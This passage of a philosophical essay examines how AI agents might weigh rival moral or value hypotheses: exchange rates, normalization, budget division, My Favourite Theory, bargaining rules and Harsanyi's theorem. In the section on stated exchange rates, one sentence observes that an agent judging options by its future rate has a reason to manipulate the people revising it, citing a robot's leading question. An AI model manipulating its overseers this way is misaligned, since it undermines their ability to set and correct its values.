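When a developer trains a translation model for accuracy and readability, the exchange rate between the two rewards is how much accuracy users would give up for easier reading. The developer can learn this by showing users pairs of translations. The weights on the rewards aren't credences, because the developer wants both qualities and isn't unsure which one is the right objective.

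An agent that averages rival hypotheses about a single objective can't find its exchange rate this way, because a user who knows which hypothesis is right has no reason to trade it off against the others. Ecoffet and Lehman similarly distinguish moral uncertainty, where one of the reward functions may turn out to be the true one, from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which searches for efficient trade-offs but doesn't determine which one to use.

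The success of a method like MO-GRPO depended on a judge who could compare the finished translations, so it isn't evidence for normalizing value hypotheses, even though the formula is the same in both cases. To judge an agent's compromise between rival hypotheses by its results, we would need to know which hypothesis is right, and then the agent would have no need to compromise. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an example by Abel and colleagues that resembles Armstrong's choice between cake and death. Baking a cake earns 1 if it is the right act, and killing three people earns 3 if that is the right act. If the agent couldn't ask which was right, it would bake the cake only if its credence in the cake hypothesis were above 3/4. The designers couldn't find out whether 3 was the right number by testing the agent's performance.

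If developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and average them, the models are rival hypotheses about what people prefer. They share a common unit as long as the assumption about errors is correct, because a one-point difference on any of them corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people choose the higher-scoring response. If one model scores politeness and another scores accuracy, the developers are combining objectives, and this unit can mislead them. The scores measure how easily people can tell responses apart on each quality, so if people agree almost unanimously about which of two responses is more polite, the politeness scores will differ by many points even if people care very little about politeness.

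Research on moral uncertainty in AI often focuses on credences and doesn't address scale. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose that an agent's credence in a moral theory should depend on how reliably it can apply the theory to each action. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either a patient or a supply of insulin. Saving the insulin scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while saving the patient scores 0 and 3. The robot has 60% credence in utilitarianism, but lowers it to 20% when evaluating the insulin option because it can't reliably predict the results. Saving the patient then has a weighted score of 1.2, compared with 0.2 for saving the insulin.

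Even with the original credences, the right room scores higher, by 1.2 to 0.6, because of the 3 in the deontological scores. If we replace the 3 with a 1, the left room scores higher with the original credences, by 0.6 to 0.4, and the right room scores higher with the adjusted ones, by 0.4 to 0.2. So the adjustment changes which room scores higher only on some scales, and Szabo and Modgil explicitly leave open how to assign these numbers.

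Their main result also depends on the zero points. They show that a robot with adjusted credences can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In their example, one form of utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and another scores them 4 and 3. The robot's credences in the two theories are 60% and 40% when it evaluates the left room, and 13% and 87% when it evaluates the right. The left room scores 0.6·1 + 0.4·4 = 2.2 and the right room scores 0.13·0 + 0.87·3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right, although both theories favour the left room by 1. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in every group reverses when we combine the groups, and argue that it isn't necessarily a mistake. But if we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, which doesn't change its preferences, the left room wins by 1 to 0.

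## What can an agent do if no unit is privileged?

Suppose nothing settles the exchange rate between two hypotheses, not even anyone's firm judgments, the spread of the functions, or a shared good. The agent still has to act. It can work with a range of rates, let people choose one, or follow a decision rule that doesn't use rates.

### Verdicts that hold across a range

An agent that can't name the right exchange rate may still be able to exclude most of the wrong ones. Let R be the set of combinations of scale factors (a_1, …, a_n) that it hasn't excluded. It then ranks X above Y only if

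p_1·a_1·(v_1(X) − v_1(Y)) + … + p_n·a_n·(v_n(X) − v_n(Y)) > 0

for every combination in R. With two hypotheses, R comes down to an interval of exchange rates. The agent needs to check only the two ends, because the sum changes at a constant rate between them.

In Mennen's choice between B and the lottery, with the A-to-B step as the unit and equal credences, the lottery is better if a_2/a_1 is above 0.6. An agent that has narrowed this ratio to between 0.7 and 3 takes the lottery, and one that has narrowed it to between 0.1 and 0.5 takes B. A range from 0.2 to 1 doesn't settle the choice, because it includes values on both sides of 0.6.

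This can happen at a wide range of credences. The three units in the earlier example gave exchange rates of 1, 1/5 and 1/9. An agent that can't rule out any of them ranks the lottery above B only if its credence in the second hypothesis is above 84%, and B above the lottery only if that credence is below 37.5%. The agent does better when a good compromise is available. For example, the policy worth (0.7, 0.7) beats both of its rivals at every rate between 3/7 and 7/3.

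When the range straddles the threshold, averaging the rates runs into the two-envelopes problem again, because the result depends on whether we average the rates or their inverses. Suppose 0.2 and 1 seem equally plausible. Their mean is 0.6, which is exactly the threshold, so B and the lottery tie. The inverse rates, a_1/a_2, are 5 and 1. Their mean is 3, which corresponds to an a_2/a_1 of 1/3, so B wins.

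Averaging also assumes that there is a correct exchange rate to estimate, but there is none if the rate is indeterminate. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes cases where an agent can't know what it ought to do from cases where what it ought to do is indeterminate, and surveys the options for guiding agents in the second kind of case.

The agent could instead treat both options as permissible and pick either. This is harmless in a single choice but risky in a series. Suppose an agent whose rates range from 0.2 to 1 swaps B for the lottery. Someone then offers to swap the lottery for B minus 0.05 on each hypothesis. The lottery is better than this offer at a rate of 1 and worse at a rate of 0.2, so the agent may accept. It then has something worse on both hypotheses than the B it started with.

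The agent can prevent this by refusing any option that ranks below one it has already turned down. But its choices then depend on its history, so two agents with the same values, credences and options may have to act differently. A simpler remedy is to pick one rate from the range and use it every time. The choice of rate is arbitrary, but the agent would otherwise have to choose arbitrarily between B and the lottery.

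### Exchange rates as stated judgments

To choose between B and the lottery, people only need to judge whether a unit on the second hypothesis is worth more than the threshold of 0.6 units on the first. They don't need to know the exact exchange rate. They can give reasons for this value judgment and change it later.

Developers often make such judgments without stating them. According to Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, work on value alignment tends to handle moral uncertainty and conflicts between values by aggregating people's views, often implicitly. In the trolley experiments, the choice between a penalty of −1 and one of −10 determined whether the agent saved five people, though it could pass for a detail of the code. Few people would think to object to a −10 in a configuration file unless the developers explained that it counts diverting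 the trolley as ten times as bad as one death.

Stating the rate doesn't make it correct, and revising it can cause losses. If people lower the rate from 1 to 0.2, an agent that has swapped B for the lottery will pay a fee to get B back. That loss may be an ordinary result of changing one's mind, but it is a reason not to revise the rate every week. An agent that judges its options by the rate it will have after the revision also has a reason to manipulate the people revising it, like the household robot with its leading question.

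An agent can also put off most of the decision. In the discussion below *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a commenter suggested making a partial settlement now, such as giving each theory half of the resources, and leaving most of the negotiation to the future. An organization whose members had different values might do the same. The aim is to keep the option of aggregating later, when people understand better how to do it. In the meantime, we should judge a rule by how well it works rather than by its elegance.

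Another proposal in the same discussion shows why an interim rule needs this kind of test. It scales the theories so that a dollar has the same value on each one at the current level of spending. Suppose each theory has diminishing returns, with value growing as the logarithm of the money spent on it. The less the agent spends on a theory, the more another dollar is worth on that theory, so the smaller its scale factor becomes. If the agent has credences of 60% and 40% and starts with equal spending, its split shifts each time it reapplies the rule, first to 60–40, then to 69–31, then to 77–23, until the less likely theory gets almost nothing.

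A fixed division avoids this spiral. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organization, considers a rule under which an agent divides her resources among moral theories and uses each share as its theory recommends. Its example is an investment banker who plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings and has 60% credence in one theory about where the money should go. If she divides the money by credence, she donates 60% of it as that theory recommends.

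Dividing a budget between theories requires no exchange rate between their units, but it can be wasteful. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and write the value of a project as a pair, with the first theory's valuation followed by the second's. For a whole budget, each theory's favourite project is worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively, and a compromise project is worth (0.7, 0.7). Half a budget achieves half as much. If each theory spends its half on its favourite, the result is (0.5, 0.5), which is worse than the compromise according to both theories. The theories' representatives would have to negotiate to reach the compromise. Many decisions also involve nothing to divide, such as whether Sophie should lie to the murderer at her door.

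Postponing a decision to keep options open also uses up time and resources, which each hypothesis values differently. Deciding how long to wait therefore requires an exchange rate, just as deciding how much to spend on advice did. The benefit of waiting also depends on what there is to learn. In *The Value of Normative Information*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) examines an argument for hedging based on the idea that learning moral truths helps people make better decisions. He finds this idea inconsistent with the parallel principle about learning ordinary facts, so the value of waiting for moral knowledge is less obvious than it seems.

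### My Favourite Theory

The simplest way to do without exchange rates is to follow the hypothesis with the highest credence, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. MacAskill and Ord objected that the rule depends on how one counts theories and ignores stakes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks its defenders can answer both objections.

The objection that the rule ignores differences in stakes assumes that it makes sense to say more is at stake on one theory than on another. If it doesn't, the objection fails.

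As for counting, defenders can treat two theories as versions of one theory only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill's counterexample is someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism but divides that credence among many versions of it, each less likely than utilitarianism. By this principle the versions are separate theories, so the person must follow utilitarianism even when every version of prioritarianism recommends something else. Gustafsson replies that this result seems wrong only if we assume either that people should do whatever is most likely to be right or that the versions belong together. The first assumption leads to cycles like the one with theories R, S and T. If the versions do belong together, defenders can adopt a better way to count theories.

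My Favourite Theory also works for hypotheses that don't supply numbers. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, points out that some moral theories only rank options, some only sort them into permissible and impermissible, and some have infinite or multidimensional values. A weighted sum is undefined for a theory that only ranks options, since we can't multiply a position in a ranking by a probability. But rules that work without numbers lose information when a theory does supply them. Tarsney's example is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right, which ignores how far an option falls short of the best one.

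Other rules treat the choice as a vote or a bargain among the hypotheses. Under the Borda rule, an option's score on each hypothesis is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and the agent weights these scores by its credences. The scores depend only on rankings, so strength of preference doesn't count. In Nash bargaining, the agent chooses the policy that maximizes the product of each hypothesis's gain over some default, with each gain raised to the power of the credence. Multiplying one function by ten multiplies every product by the same number, so the units don't affect the choice, but the default does. Suppose three policies are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) at equal credences. If the default is worth (0, 0), the agent chooses the compromise, (0.7, 0.7). If it is worth (0.6, 0), the agent randomizes, with a 1/3 chance of the first policy and a 2/3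 chance of the compromise. Armstrong adds that under any efficient rule of this kind, misstating a hypothesis's utilities can sometimes lead to a result that is better by its true utilities, unless the rule makes one hypothesis a dictator.

### A plan that is worse on every hypothesis

Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory in an earlier paper with Olle Torpman. His second thoughts concern cases where an agent expects its credences to change. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and knows that a new paper contains a good argument for one of them, but doesn't know which. The argument will raise the agent's credence in that theory to 60%. The agent will then have to choose between a safe option and a one-sided option that suits whichever theory the paper supports.

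| The paper supports | Credences afterwards | One-sided option | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 60% and 40% | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Second theory | 40% and 60% | (1, 5) | (4, 4) |

An agent that follows its favourite theory will take the one-sided option in either case, because 5 is more than 4. If the first theory is correct, then by Bayes' rule the paper has a 60% chance of supporting it, so on that theory the plan is worth 0.6·5 + 0.4·1 = 3.4. Always taking the safe option is worth 4. The numbers are the same on the second theory. The agent's plan is therefore worse on both theories than always taking the safe option, and the agent can work this out before the paper appears. Each total uses only one theory's values, so this objection doesn't depend on comparing values across theories.

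The agent goes wrong by responding too strongly to weak evidence. If the paper raised the agent's credence to 80%, the one-sided plan would be worth 0.8·5 + 0.2·1 = 4.2 on each theory, so following it would be sensible. The plan is worse than the safe one if the new credence is below 75%.

An agent with a fixed exchange rate can't make this mistake. If the paper supports the first theory, the agent takes the one-sided option only if 0.6·1 is greater than 0.4·3·r, so r must be below 0.5. If the paper supports the second, r must be above 2. No single rate satisfies both conditions. An agent that uses a range from 0.4 to 3 can make the mistake, because the one-sided option is permissible in both cases. To avoid it, the agent has to choose a whole plan in advance or use one rate.

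The same argument applies to choosing whatever is most likely to be right, to the Borda rule, and to range and variance normalization when the agent normalizes over its current options. With two options and two opposed theories, all of these rules pick the option preferred by the theory with more credence. Gustafsson thinks this is hard to avoid. Without comparisons between the theories, all we can say about the choice is that they disagree and that one is slightly more credible.

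One reply is that the agent should settle on a plan at the start and stick to it. Neither theory recommends taking the one-sided option in both cases, so an agent that picked a theory before the paper appeared would avoid the bad plan. Gustafsson objects that the agent would then have to ignore the paper's argument, and that there is no reason why decisions made at the time of planning should bind later choices. The first objection is stronger, because an agent that had committed to the first theory would go on following it even after seeing evidence for the second.

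A normalizing agent could take more options into account. If it normalizes over every plan available at the start, it chooses the safe option both times. But its choice after reading the paper depends on options it would have had only if the paper had supported the other theory. Normalizing over all possible options doesn't work for theories with no upper limit on value, such as total utilitarianism, where more happiness is always possible. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's fundamental prior avoids this problem, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on probabilities it had in the past.

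The probability of the news in these calculations depends on which theory is true, which may also seem odd. If we use 50% in both calculations, the one-sided plan comes out even worse, at 3 against 4. But Gustafsson argues against this, because it would condemn weighted sums in a case where they seem right. Suppose the theories share a unit and the paper will raise the agent's credence in whichever theory it supports to 75%. The options afterwards are worth (5, 1) and (2, 6) if it supports the first theory, with the values reversed if it supports the second. The first option then has an expected value of 0.75·5 + 0.25·1 = 4, and the second option has 0.75·2 + 0.25·6 = 3. Yet with probabilities of 50%, always taking the first option would score 3 on each theory, and always taking the second would score 4.

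The example can also seem contrived, since the paper's conclusion determines which options the agent gets. Gustafsson avoids this by adding a coin toss unrelated to the paper. The safe option is now worth (6, 6), and the coin decides whether the one-sided option is worth (7, 1) or (1, 7). The agent takes the one-sided option whenever it is better according to the theory that the paper supported. With a credence of 60%, this plan is worth 0.6·6.5 + 0.4·3.5 = 5.3 on each theory, whereas always taking the safe option is worth 6.

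### Carr's rule

Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* keeps the weighted sum but drops the theories. Whichever moral theory is correct determines a utility function V, and the agent divides its credence directly among the values that V might give each option. The expected value of an option x is then

the sum, over every possible value k, of k·P(V(x) = k).

The agent could treat an option's value as an unknown amount, like the money in a sealed envelope that may hold $2 or $10. It doesn't need to say which theory would make the option worth 2, or compare that theory's unit with another's.

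In Mennen's example, one agent is sure of the values of A and B and unsure only about C, so its unit is the A-to-B step and it takes the lottery. Another is sure of the values of A and C and unsure only about B, so its unit is the A-to-C step and it takes B. The agents agree on all the information V contains about preferences, since both think the A-to-C step is equally likely to be two or ten times the A-to-B step. They differ only in which step they hold fixed. This is a choice of exchange rate, so the difficulty remains even though neither agent has mentioned a theory.

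So the rule moves the question of scale into the credences. Aboodi accepts that the problem is gone once an agent has justified credences in functions that share a unit, but notes that Carr gives no example of how an agent could come to have them. Inti's comparison would have been no less justified if she had thought of her two functions about eating fish as moral theories, so she gained nothing by avoiding theories. Aboodi suspects that Carr's rule works only where an agent could justify openly comparing theories. An AI system that infers one hypothesis from one group of people and a second from another group looks more like Extani, whose two functions had no common unit.

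Gustafsson raises a similar objection to the absolute scale of value. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support it equally well however much it is amplified, so any division of credence between utilitarianism and an amplified version of it is arbitrary, and so are the resulting expected values.

### Can an agent do without exchange rates?

By Harsanyi's theorem, an agent acts as if it had exchange rates if its overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms and respects unanimity. This is true even if nobody wrote the rates down or thinks they mean anything.

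This is true, but the theorem is about a complete ranking, and a few actual choices reveal much less about the agent's exchange rate. For example, if an agent with equal credences takes Mennen's lottery, we learn only that its exchange rate is at least 0.6. An agent can also reject one of the premises, and the table lists what it gives up by doing so.

| Premise rejected | Example of a rule | What the agent gives up |
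|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Act only on verdicts that hold across a range | Guidance when the range straddles a threshold, and safety in a series of choices unless it tracks what it has turned down |
| Transitivity | Side with the majority of credence in each pair | Protection against paying fees to go around in a circle |
| Continuity | Follow the favourite theory and break ties with the next | Any response to large stakes on less likely hypotheses |
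| Independence | Minimize the largest weighted shortfall | The ability to carry out its own coin toss, unless it commits in advance |
| Unanimity | Use geometric means of the hypotheses' values | Some trades that are better on every hypothesis |

An agent that minimizes the largest shortfall violates Independence because it prefers a coin toss between two one-sided actions to either action. Once the coin has landed, the agent is left with one of those actions and would rather toss again.

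Range normalization within each decision isn't in the table because it can satisfy all the premises for any one set of options. But the exchange rate changes from one set to the next, and Gustafsson's example shows how large the resulting loss can be. The theorem also doesn't apply if some of the agent's hypotheses don't satisfy the axioms, such as the theories Tarsney discusses that only sort options into permissible and impermissible. The agent then has to add structure to those theories, remove structure from the others, or aggregate in stages. Tarsney tentatively prefers aggregating in stages as the least bad option.

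Completeness seems the easiest premise to give up. Riedener found it the hardest to defend, and an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid Gustafsson's bad plan by picking any exchange rate in its range and keeping to it. Gustafsson similarly concludes that maximizing a weighted sum may still be the best approach even if its exchange rates are arbitrary, provided that they stay the same. The only alternative Gustafsson leaves open is that rationality requires certainty about morality, which would remove the need for exchange rates but wouldn't help anyone decide which theory to be certain of.
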